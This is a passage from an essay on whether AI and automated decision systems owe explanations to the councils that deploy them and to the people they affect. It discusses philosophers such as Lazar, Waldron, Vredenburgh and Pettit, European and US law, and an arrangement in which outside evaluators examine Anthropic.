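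So the analogy applies to a reliable executor that chooses the ends, but it has much less force when the executor only finds the means to ends the principal has set. Raz's independence condition suggested the same distinction for the council, between judging roofs and dividing the money.

The two people in the analogy also make the same choices, so understanding doesn't require worse results, whereas the council would have to give up 300 correct decisions a year to get System B's reasons. Lazar claims only that relying on opaque processes makes a community less self-determining. The horoscope analogy supports that claim, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much accuracy to give up for understanding.

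### What an agent owes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron derives a similar duty from the familiar relationship between a client and her estate agent, lawyer or accountant. In *Accountability: Fundamental to Democracy* (2014), he distinguishes this "agent-accountability" from the "forensic" kind, in which a tribunal judges someone's conduct by an established norm. Bovens's definition covers both, since his forum can be a court with no stake in the matter. Waldron focuses on the case where the person asking for an account is the one whose business the agent is handling.

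An estate agent handles his client's money and makes commitments in her name, so he owes her an account whenever she asks for one, even if she doesn't suspect him of anything and isn't thinking of dismissing him. Waldron argues that officials stand in the same relation to the public and owe it an account of even their "wisest and most impeccable behaviour". If he is right, perfect results would not release an executor from the duty to explain.

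The agent must also give the account himself rather than tell his client to find out for herself, and as far as possible he must put it in a form she can understand. Waldron treats this as part of accountability itself, not just a preliminary to punishment. So a developer who answered a councillor's question with a million lines of computer logs would not have given her an account.

A client can also choose her own standards. Unlike a court, which has to apply existing law, she may judge her agent by a concern that occurred to her this morning. An accuracy figure only measures performance against criteria fixed in advance. If councillors began to worry that the grants were drawing young families out of the older streets, the 98% figure would not help them find out whether this was happening.

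Waldron uses the Venetian republic to show how a government can serve the public without being accountable to it. Venetians accepted that government was public business. The senate scrutinised officials, and the law and standards of civic virtue constrained them, but ordinary people had no active right to demand an account. A town with an excellent but silent executor would be in much the same position. Its people might do very well, but they would be beneficiaries rather than principals.

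Giving an agent wide discretion doesn't remove its duty to give reasons. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament should not take instructions from his constituents. Three years later he still gave them a long account of his votes and speeches on the American crisis, and in 1780, when they found fault with his record and voted him out, he accepted the result. Waldron thinks accountability is likely to matter more when the agent has no instructions. That seems relevant to AI systems that receive a broad goal and work out the rest themselves.

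One weakness of the comparison with commerce is that clients can waive what their agents owe them. Many investors want to see only the annual return. If the councillors chose System A knowing that it gave no reasons, they seem to have waived their own claim to reasons. But councillors are agents as well as principals, because they are spending the town's money. Waldron points out that people in the middle of a chain of accountability have a duty to those at the top to hold the people below to account. If System A gives the council no reasons, its members can explain to the town why they bought the system, but not why it refused so many houses by the river.

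Other democratic theorists reach a similar conclusion about the officials who apply the law. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes its test of democratic legitimacy from Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, which requires a public authority to connect its decision to the relevant facts and applicable rules in a way that is accessible to the people affected. On this view, officials have authority because they carry out what a democratic assembly decided, and the public can't check whether they are doing so without seeing reasons that link the decision to the law. A model that learns from past cases may not provide such a reason. If it refuses a household because the application resembles ones that officials refused before, the refusal is based on a statistical pattern that the council never voted for.

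### An executor that is never wrong

If an executor always decided correctly, it is not obvious who could complain. Lazar concedes that the person affected often couldn't. Someone refused a grant she wasn't entitled to might have a grievance about due process, but the refusal itself was justified. He thinks everybody else can complain, because the community has a right to determine who exercises power over it. People have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator.

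That reply is most convincing against an executor that seized power, but an elected council appointed System A and can dismiss it. The remaining complaint is that the council can't see whether the system does the job as the council authorised. This will seem a small loss to someone who cares only that the right households get the money. Lazar and Waldron must hold that not knowing how others conduct your affairs is bad in itself. The examples of the horoscope and the estate agent make that plausible but don't prove it.

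In practice executors make mistakes, and Lazar argues that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely for long. He also explains why London's medical examples don't generalise. Researchers can test a drug in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Much of government lacks these conditions. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicted that he would be rearrested, nobody will find out whether the prediction was true. The grant scheme falls between medicine and detention, since a surveyor can reinspect a roof but no experiment will establish how much hardship should count.

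Lazar accepts that results can sometimes override procedure, but only if the end is valuable enough and nothing comparably valuable could be achieved in a less objectionable way. Even then, he says, a "moral residue" remains. Suppose a flood damages 3,000 homes and only an opaque system can direct the repair crews fast enough to keep people safe. On his account, the town could use the system but would still have a reason to look for a way to do the same work while giving explanations.

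The council's everyday choice is less clear. System B is the less objectionable means, but it is hard to say whether its results are "comparably valuable" to System A's. Lazar does not say how much accuracy is worth giving up for legitimacy. Someone who gave legitimacy only modest weight could accept every premise of his argument and still choose System A.

### Explaining the system instead of each decision

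The council might try to avoid the choice by explaining System A as a whole. Lazar allows this. Because the duty is owed mainly to the political community, he requires only that the powerful be able to explain their decisions when called on, not that they explain every one. They may show that either the individual decisions or the decision system meets the standard, depending on the stakes and what is feasible. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly holds that nobody needs to be able to dissect every output, as long as the system's governing framework is public and gives reasons ordinary people can understand.

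The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk thinks explanations of the system are often better. *Beyond Transparency* proposes treating citizens as "co-principals" in whose name the government set the system up, and asks what information would help them judge it. Some American authorities use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Learning that an algorithm used a parent's zip code or shopping habits might explain why it flagged a family, but it wouldn't show that the flag was appropriate. Pamuk would instead have officials defend the system by explaining, for example, why it optimises a particular measure, how well its makers trained it to do so, and who gains and loses from it across society.

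Another of her cases is the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked in the first month and a half. The government did not explain how it was using the tool. It could have published the phrases the tool treated as suspicious, but this would have left larger questions open, including what should count as support for terrorism and how many mistaken revocations are acceptable.

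Pamuk asks for justifications, whereas Lazar insists on explanations. Lazar argues that a justification leaves out how anyone reached the decision and whether they had the authority to make it. People may also need an explanation most when no justification exists. The two views are closer than this suggests, because Pamuk's justifications draw on causal information about the system, and she expects opponents to challenge them in public.

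If an account of the whole system is enough to satisfy a principal's claim to reasons, that claim is a weaker argument for System B than it first seemed. The council could publish System A's purpose, training data, error rates and effects on different neighbourhoods, and defend them at a public meeting. But such an account mostly describes what the designers intended, and it would look the same if the system were refusing households because of their street. To rule that out, the council would need evidence about how the system reaches at least some of its decisions.

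### Who has to understand

The demand for explanations also depends on who must be able to follow them. Requiring every citizen to understand would be too strict, since some people have no interest in grant policy and others would struggle with any explanation of it. Lazar says that citizenship requires effort from citizens themselves and that nobody has to tailor explanations to each individual.

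He asks instead that any reasonably competent citizen should be able to determine that power is legitimate and properly authorised, without having to understand every detail of the system. This is a sensible standard for the grant scheme, where a resident could follow the income limit and the error rates in an evening. It is harder to apply to a system whose evidence only specialists can assess, because even a competent citizen would have to take their word for most of it.

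Waldron would put some of that burden back on the executor, since a professional must find ways to make difficult matters clear to a client. He also holds that individuals, minorities and local groups, as well as the people as a whole, can demand an account from officials, who may not tell them that it's none of their business. But the duty he describes applies only as far as explanation is possible. If no human could understand an AI executor's grounds, it is unclear whether Waldron would excuse the executor or conclude that nobody should have given it the job.

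Lazar suggests that a trusted deputy could examine what the public can't, in reply to the objection that some systems stop working if everybody knows how they operate. An army should not explain its AI-assisted decisions to the enemy, but it should explain them in a secure setting to elected representatives whom the public has entrusted with oversight. He thinks the demand for explanation is just as strong in this case, although fewer people hear the explanation.

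Relying on deputies also creates problems. Pamuk warns that disclosing technical details mainly empowers the experts who can interpret them. These experts choose what to simplify and what to leave out, and they must decide what counts as bias before they can report any. Government officials often don't understand the systems they use, so they hire outside experts, who may work for the company that built the system. The public then depends on people it did not choose and can't easily dismiss. A good deputy would therefore need expertise, independence and a duty to report back.

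### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

An arrangement at the AI company Anthropic shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this unpublished information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

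Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The same article reports that METR will publish its assessments and that Anthropic can't veto them, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

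That last term helps a reasonably competent citizen, who can't read the missing passages but can learn whether a specialist who did read them thinks the company had a good reason to remove them. METR did something similar in an earlier pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. A reader still has to trust METR, but she knows more precisely what she is trusting it about.

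Lazar's argument supports some of these limits better than others. He accepts secrecy when disclosure would defeat a system's purpose, provided that the public's representatives can see the withheld information. He is much less sympathetic to companies that use proprietary privilege to hide their procedures. His exception therefore covers keeping dangerous information from malicious actors, but protecting commercial secrets is harder to defend under his argument. Details of a model's architecture might be dangerous information, a commercial secret, or both.

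Critics have concentrated on METR's independence. A month before the announcement, when Anthropic had only promised the access, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thought an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit. But IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

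Money and friendships matter, but the source of the evaluators' authority matters more. Anthropic likens the evaluators to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners get their power from the state, and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. METR can question the company and publish a judgement, and bad publicity is a real consequence, so the arrangement meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability. But the public did not appoint METR and can't replace it, so it is not a deputy in Lazar's sense, however well it does the work.

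Whether the public is Anthropic's principal is also debatable. Waldron's argument applies to agents who conduct someone else's business, and a private company mostly conducts its own. The public's claim to an account has to rest instead on Lazar's premise that technology companies already govern people in some respects, for instance when they decide which requests a chatbot will refuse. If he is right, the lack of public authorisation strengthens the case for an explanation, and an evaluator whom the company can dismiss satisfies only part of the public's claim.

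## The right to an explanation for people a decision affects

A family that the council turns away did not hire anyone to decide its application, so its claim to reasons has to rest on what the decision does to the family, not on what an agent owes a client. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the best-known argument of this kind in *The Right to Explanation* (2022).

She begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police arrest Josef K. and the state executes him a year later without ever telling him the charge. Milder versions happen in real institutions. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers to help the city decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why.

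### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Anyone who proposes a right must show that it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. A burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it.

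The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is "informed self-advocacy", which consists of several abilities. People need to be able to tell decision-makers about their interests and values so that they have some influence on the rules, which she calls representation. They also need to be able to plan their conduct to qualify under the existing rules (agency) and to get mistakes and unfairness corrected (accountability).

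Suppose System A refuses a woman with a leaking roof. Her earnings are below the council's limit, but the rule counts all the money her household received in the past twelve months, including a lump sum her insurer paid after a storm. The refusal is therefore correct. But she sees only the word "refused", so she doesn't know that she could wait four months, until the payment no longer counts, and apply again. Nor can she tell the councillors that their rule penalises people who insure their homes.

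This is a problem for the outcome-based view, because more accuracy would not help her. If System A were always right, nobody would need an explanation to correct its mistakes, but without one she would still lose the chance to wait or to object to the rule. An explanation serves agency and representation even when the decision is right. It also serves accountability whenever the decision could be wrong, because she needs to know the grounds before she can tell whether it is.

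Vredenburgh limits her argument to hierarchical, non-voluntary institutions, whether public or private. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and knowledge of the rules and facts is spread across many offices. She counts an institution as non-voluntary when it distributes something too important to do without. For example, a family that can't fix its roof without a repair grant has little real choice about applying for one.

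Opacity threatens people's ability to advocate for themselves. An institution's power and complexity make that ability important, but they also make the institution hard to follow. Vredenburgh thinks a paper bureaucracy can be as opaque as a neural network, and her argument applies to both.

### Rules, reasons and causes

An explanation of a decision could describe the decision-maker's motives, the causes of the outcome or the reasons in favour of the decision. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation covers what she calls rule-based normative explanations and rule-based causal explanations, but does not usually include motives.

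A normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or applying it in this case. Strictly speaking, this is a justification rather than an explanation. The council might write that it counts lump sums because it wants the money to go to households that can't pay for repairs themselves. The woman could then reply that her insurance money went on emergency work to the same roof, so it didn't leave her able to pay for the rest. She could not have made that point knowing only the rule.

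Causal explanations tell people what they would generally have to do to get the result they want. They describe patterns across a population, such as what tends to make borrowers repay their loans, rather than the history of a single decision. They also discourage people from gaming the rules. If a university ranking uses recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university that knows only this will build a gym, while one that knows what improves student welfare can work on that instead.

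Some people can hold institutions to account with much less than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. The score was enough evidence for his father to file a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh thinks that most people in Behm's position would have done nothing. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether credit scores measure that.

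### Whether the cost is tolerable

Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about how detailed explanations should be. Explanations simple enough for ordinary people to follow may leave out what matters, but only experts can use detailed ones. Institutions could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but this would be burdensome because they would have to collect a lot of information about that person and record every small step of the decision.

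Her solution is that institutions need only describe their rules at a high level, but should give people free access to experts who can help them use the description. Institutions can still use a complex model to make the decisions. Computer scientists can build a simpler model with explicit rules and test how often its outputs match the original's on new cases, and the institution can use the simpler rules for its explanations.

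The Australian Robodebt scheme is her main evidence that general information can be enough. Once campaigners publicised that the scheme averaged people's incomes over the year, people with seasonal work could see why their debt notices were wrong, even though nobody had explained their individual cases. The need for experts is clearest in Indiana's pilot programme to automate welfare eligibility decisions. Claimants received "failure to cooperate" notices, and a state senator pointed out that they could previously have phoned a caseworker to learn which form or signature was missing.

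This makes Vredenburgh's right less demanding than it first appears. The council wrote the grant criteria, so it can publish them along with its reasons without knowing how System A works. Since 98% of the system's decisions match the criteria, publishing them would describe its behaviour fairly well. The woman still wouldn't know which criterion excluded her. If there were a dozen, she would have to guess or ask a free adviser to go through her file. So the council might keep System A and still meet much of the demand by paying for advisers.

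Some systems are too complex for any simple set of rules to describe accurately. For these, Vredenburgh argues that when the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, it must not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to understand how to comply with its rules. Abstract explanations are more acceptable when the institution distributes benefits for which people compete, because what matters then is that the competitors are equally well informed. The council's grants look like entitlements if it pays every household that qualifies, but more like competitive benefits if it has money for only a few of those households.

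By choosing System B, the council also accepts more mistakes, 500 a year instead of System A's 200. Suppose that half of each system's mistakes are wrongful refusals, and that System B's 95% is its accuracy before appeals. System B then wrongly refuses 250 families and System A 100. If 150 of the 250 appealed and won, the two systems would leave the same number of families wrongly refused. That would require 60% of the families System B wrongly refused to appeal successfully, though they may not realise that anything went wrong. Appeals also wouldn't correct System B's 250 wrongful payments, since nobody appeals against receiving money. A family that System B wrongly refused and that never appealed would have a serious complaint against the council's choice. It is hard to say whether that complaint makes the loss of accuracy intolerable, and Vredenburgh's test doesn't provide a way to calculate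 this.

### Superfluous, impossible or second best

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that the state should act on grounds its citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They conclude that the right is either superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure the benefits people want from it.

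These objections apply to different steps of Vredenburgh's argument. If explanations are superfluous, or if something else works better, they aren't necessary in her sense, which requires that they protect self-advocacy better than the alternatives do. If they are impossible to obtain, her claim that the burden of providing them is tolerable fails.

An explanation might be unnecessary if anyone System A refused could have an officer decide her application again from the beginning. The officer would correct many mistakes without anyone finding out how System A had made them. This might serve accountability better than an explanation would, because the applicant wouldn't have to find the fault herself. But it would not help the woman with the insurance money. Her refusal was correct, so the officer would refuse her again, and she would learn nothing from that unless the officer also explained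 the rule.

The objection that explanation is impossible is strongest against a demand to know how a neural network produced a particular output. Vredenburgh can reply that she asks only for rules and reasons. Buijsman replies that institutions need to be able to explain their decisions, but not necessarily their software. He recommends arrangements in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system that helped them. For example, the council could have System A pick out doubtful applications and leave the decisions to officers who can give their reasons. That would avoid the problem, but officers would have to do some of the work that System A was meant to save them.

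The idea that explanations may not be the best means is older. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) accept that institutions can give more meaningful information about algorithms than many people think, but worry that this creates a "transparency fallacy", in which people seem to have a remedy but get no real help. Individual rights in privacy law have tended to put an unreasonable burden on ordinary people, who must discover and pursue each problem themselves. Edwards and Veale would keep such rights but pay more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on the public's behalf.

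Vredenburgh accepts much of this. She says an explanation is useless without an appeals process, and the free experts she proposes are meant to lighten the burden on individuals. She adds that it is sometimes better to reduce people's need for self-advocacy, for instance by creating more routes to a scarce good so that less depends on knowing how to play by the rules. American discrimination law takes another approach, requiring an employer to justify its hiring practice once a troubling statistical pattern appears. Like Taylor's proposal to judge systems by their effects, this works well for injustices that affect many people, but statistics would not have told the woman about the twelve-month rule.

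Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in social and scientific policy. This is a good objection to the view that automation itself creates the right, but it has less force against Vredenburgh, who would demand the same explanations from a human bureaucracy.

Finally, Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. One answer is that nobody knows in advance which families System A will wrongly refuse, so a protection can reach them only if it is open to everyone the system refuses. They could then ask what else the council might do with the money. A better answer is that explanations also help applicants who were correctly refused to plan their next steps,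 and correct refusals are far more common than wrongful ones. Karlan and Kugelberg's case seems strong against a right to learn how a system works. It is weaker against a right to be told which rule decided the matter and why the institution has that rule, because providing this costs little when the rules already exist.

### When the criteria are not known in advance

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself support a general right to explanation. They base their objection on decisions for which the rules do not already exist. Véliz does not defend opaque algorithms in general, since she co-wrote the reply to London's aspirin analogy.

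Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. In "open-ended" decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria instead of applying ones set in advance, both requirements conflict with the accuracy of the decision. They find this conflict in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI systems. A rule that always required full explanations would therefore make decisions systematically worse.

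A council might ask a surveyor to find the ten houses most worth saving. After thirty years, she can often tell that a building is about to deteriorate before she can say how she knows. If the council accepts only reasons that an outsider can check, she will rely on crack widths and damp readings and ignore the rest of what she has noticed. Her reasons will be true, but her choices will be worse. If she instead follows her judgement and cites the crack widths afterwards, her choices will be better but her explanation will be unreliable.

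This objection is to the claim that the burden of a right to explanation is tolerable. Vredenburgh wanted institutions to keep the benefits of complexity by using complex models to make decisions and simpler rules to explain them. But when a decision is open-ended, the simpler rules may differ too much from what drives it for anyone to rely on them.

One reply is to limit the right to decisions that apply rules. This fits Vredenburgh's argument well, since her examples are mostly rule-governed institutions and she requires explanations to cite a rule. The income limit in the grant scheme is fixed in advance, so the council can cite it truthfully and anyone can check a payslip against it. The objection has more force when the council asks an executor to weigh a family's hardship against the value of a historic building.

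A study can measure accuracy only where people already agree on the right answer, so the studies that Buijsman cites on accuracy and explainability may be weak evidence about decisions whose criteria are still unknown.

Cordasco and Véliz think that legality, fairness and trust can still require full explanations. Legality, for example, requires a public body that spends money under published criteria to be able to show that it followed them. So the refused applicant may well be entitled to the same letter as before, but on a different basis. This change of basis matters more for private decisions without published criteria, such as a firm's choice of a new manager, where self-advocacy might have been the main reason to explain anything.

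### What European law grants

In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. The European Union generalised the idea in 1995 and later included it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this history and sets out the current rules.

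Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing someone a social benefit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A council in the EU would probably need a law that authorised System A. It could not avoid the restriction by having an officer click "approve" on every result, because European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Buying scores from a company and making the final decision itself might not avoid the restriction either. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case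 about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it.

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask whether an organisation has made an automated decision about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but doesn't create rights by itself.

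The Court of Justice largely settled the argument on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because an automated check had rated her credit too low. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If a company claims that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide proper information.

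The word "actually" makes the ruling stricter than Vredenburgh's proposal in one respect. She allows institutions to explain decisions by rules that are only approximately true of a complex process. Under the ruling, an institution must find out which principles it applied before it can describe them, and the council can't do this for System A. It is a separate and difficult question whether a system's stated reasons are the ones that determined its output.

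People have these rights even when the decision is correct. The customer in the Austrian case did not have to prove that her credit was good before asking how the agency had rated it. The possibility of error is still one reason for the right, since the court treated explanations partly as a means of contesting decisions. An explanation also doesn't entitle anyone to a different result. The woman with the insurance money would still have to wait four months even if she received a perfect explanation of the twelve-month rule.

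### The Uber fine

A large fine in 2026 shows that the legality of an automated decision may depend little on its accuracy. The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's privacy regulators cooperate, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch regulator, which handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, found that the company had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers gave them low ratings. It had also permanently closed the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

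The regulator fined Uber for making fully automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them. The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint, and its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the first violation to the "complete absence of human intervention". Neither finding depends on whether a driver deserved to lose his account. Even if Uber's software had identified fraud perfectly, a driver who had cheated would have had the same right to human involvement and information as an honest one.

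Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and it denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. No court has given a final judgment, so the case shows only how a regulator reads the law. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the same regulator wrote in a March 2025 draft of more general guidance that human assessors must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, and in April 2026 it opened a consultation on the right to an explanation.

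Other governments have become more permissive. Rijo reports that Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now lets organisations make most significant automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a more explicit right. When a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, she can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. The high-risk list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, although it is debatable whether a home repair grant is essential.

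To use the right, a person must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A correct decision can meet this condition, because the condition concerns harm rather than error. Article 86 also requires an explanation of both the system's role, which is part of how the decision came about, and the main elements of the decision, which are closer to the institution's own grounds. Dirutigliano and Baldini's *The Right to Explanation* (2025), which shares Vredenburgh's title, treats Article 86 as innovative but flawed.

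Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so the original timetable may change.

### Credit and the Colorado rules

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but federal credit law has long required lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing them, even when the refusal is correct. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this to mean that lenders could not avoid giving reasons by saying their models were too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew the circulars in May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the duty is in the statute and remains in force.

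Colorado is extending a similar duty to other fields. In May 2026, its legislature re-enacted the state's law on automated decisions as SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires explanations of consequential decisions. Here too, the duty depends on the importance of the decision, not on whether it was mistaken.

The state's Department of Law is now writing rules on automated decisions, and much depends on what the rules count as an explanation. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, commented on an interim draft of 6 October in *Making review rights usable* (2026). Thornhill points out that an applicant learns very little if she is told only that an employer considered her "employment information". If she is told that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can dispute the record, the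 requirement or the way the employer applied it. Thornhill also wants the rules to distinguish the factors that produced a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, which resembles the distinction between explanation and justification. The department has not adopted these proposals. Without something like them, an institution might comply by listing categories of data, which would help hardly anyone.

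### From applicants to principals

The applicants' arguments don't all apply directly to the councillors. Councillors don't have to qualify for a grant under their own rules, so they don't need agency in Vredenburgh's sense. They also don't need representation, because applicants make representations to them. Accountability matters to them as much as to anyone, but they will usually be more interested in how the whole system behaves than in why it refused one household.

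Applicants are also in a weaker position than the council. Vredenburgh says self-advocacy matters because authority is unequal and knowledge is scattered. Applicants lack both authority and knowledge, whereas the council lacks only knowledge, since it chose the system and can cancel the contract. This difference could shrink if the executor became much more capable than its overseers. If a town could no longer run its services without an AI system, the council would have the formal power to dismiss it but little practical ability to do so. The council would then depend on a system it didn't understand, much as applicants do now. Vredenburgh doesn't extend her argument this far, but her reasons seem to apply.

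The objection from accuracy carries over more easily than the right to an explanation does. People are likely to want the most capable AI systems for open-ended work, such as planning research or choosing a strategy, where nobody can state the criteria in advance. If Cordasco and Véliz are right, demanding checkable reasons would worsen results most in this kind of work. A principal may demand those reasons anyway, or accept fewer reasons in return for better results, as long as it can answer for that choice to those above it. But it can't make the same choice on behalf of the people its decisions affect. Even if every councillor were content with System A giving no reasons, the applicants would still have a claim to an explanation.

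Those claims also give the council its own reason to want the grounds for a decision. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, an organisation must be able to tell people which principles it applied, and it can't do so if its executor won't reveal them. A council with this duty therefore has to choose an executor whose decisions it can explain, whatever it thinks about its own right to reasons. The duty arises only when a decision is about a particular person. If the council asks an AI system to write its software or plan its budget for the next decade, there may be no individual who can demand an explanation, and the councillors' claim to one then depends on the arguments about authorisation and agency.

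## What it takes to contest a decision

A person who can't understand the reasons for a decision may still be able to get it changed. Some political theorists think this power matters most, and that people need to understand decisions mainly so they can challenge them.

### Pettit's contestatory democracy

Philip Pettit developed this view in *Republicanism* (1997). A slave with a kindly master may live for years without interference, but Pettit says she is still unfree, because she lives well only as long as her master chooses. He calls this dependence domination. Governments constantly interfere with people by taxing and punishing them. For this not to be domination, Pettit argues, the people under a power must always be able to challenge it effectively when it ignores their interests and opinions. He doesn't use consent as the test because nobody consents to everything a government does.

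In later work Pettit compared citizens to authors and editors. As authors, they shape policy indirectly by voting, and as editors, they challenge particular laws and decisions. A challenger gets an impartial hearing, often before a tribunal or an ombudsman, but not a veto, because then anyone could block any tax. If she loses and the system works well, she can attribute her defeat to bad luck rather than to officials' indifference to people like her.

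This gives applicants a complaint about System A even if it is right 98% of the time. They do well only because the system happens to be accurate, and they could do nothing if that changed. They also depend on the council's will, since the council can retrain or replace the system whenever it likes. This is true even if software has no will of its own and so can't dominate anyone. If an independent officer heard appeals against System A's refusals, much of Pettit's objection would disappear, even though the system still gave no reasons.

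Pettit also says that effective challenge requires a channel through which people can object, a forum that will consider the objection properly, and a basis for objecting. To provide that basis, officials have to decide on considerations that others can assess. Contestability in his theory therefore depends partly on the grounds for a decision, but the theory leaves open how much a challenger needs to know.

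### Arguing about norms

In *Beyond Explainability* (2022), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that a person contesting a decision needs a justification more than an explanation. They treat justifiability and contestability as the key requirements for legitimacy. An explanation depends only on the system it describes. A justification is a claim that the decision conforms to a norm outside the system, such as a law or a stated objective, and a contestation is a claim that it conflicts with one.

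*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that leaves out the norm. A bank's model starts from a risk score of 0.4. It adds 0.2 for the applicant's low income and 0.3 for two recent defaults, then subtracts 0.1 for her stable job. The total of 0.8 is above the bank's limit, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant now knows which factors produced the score, and if she defaulted only once, she can say so. But she has not learned why the bank thinks it acceptable to refuse people at that level of risk.

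*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high relative to her income, and defends the refusal by citing its responsible lending policy. The applicant could object that the bank has the wrong figures, or accept the figures and argue that a fair lending norm should override the policy. The explanation, her debt ratio, is enough for the factual objection, but she needs the justification, the bank's policy, to make the normative one. The woman whose insurance payment was counted as income would have to make a normative objection.

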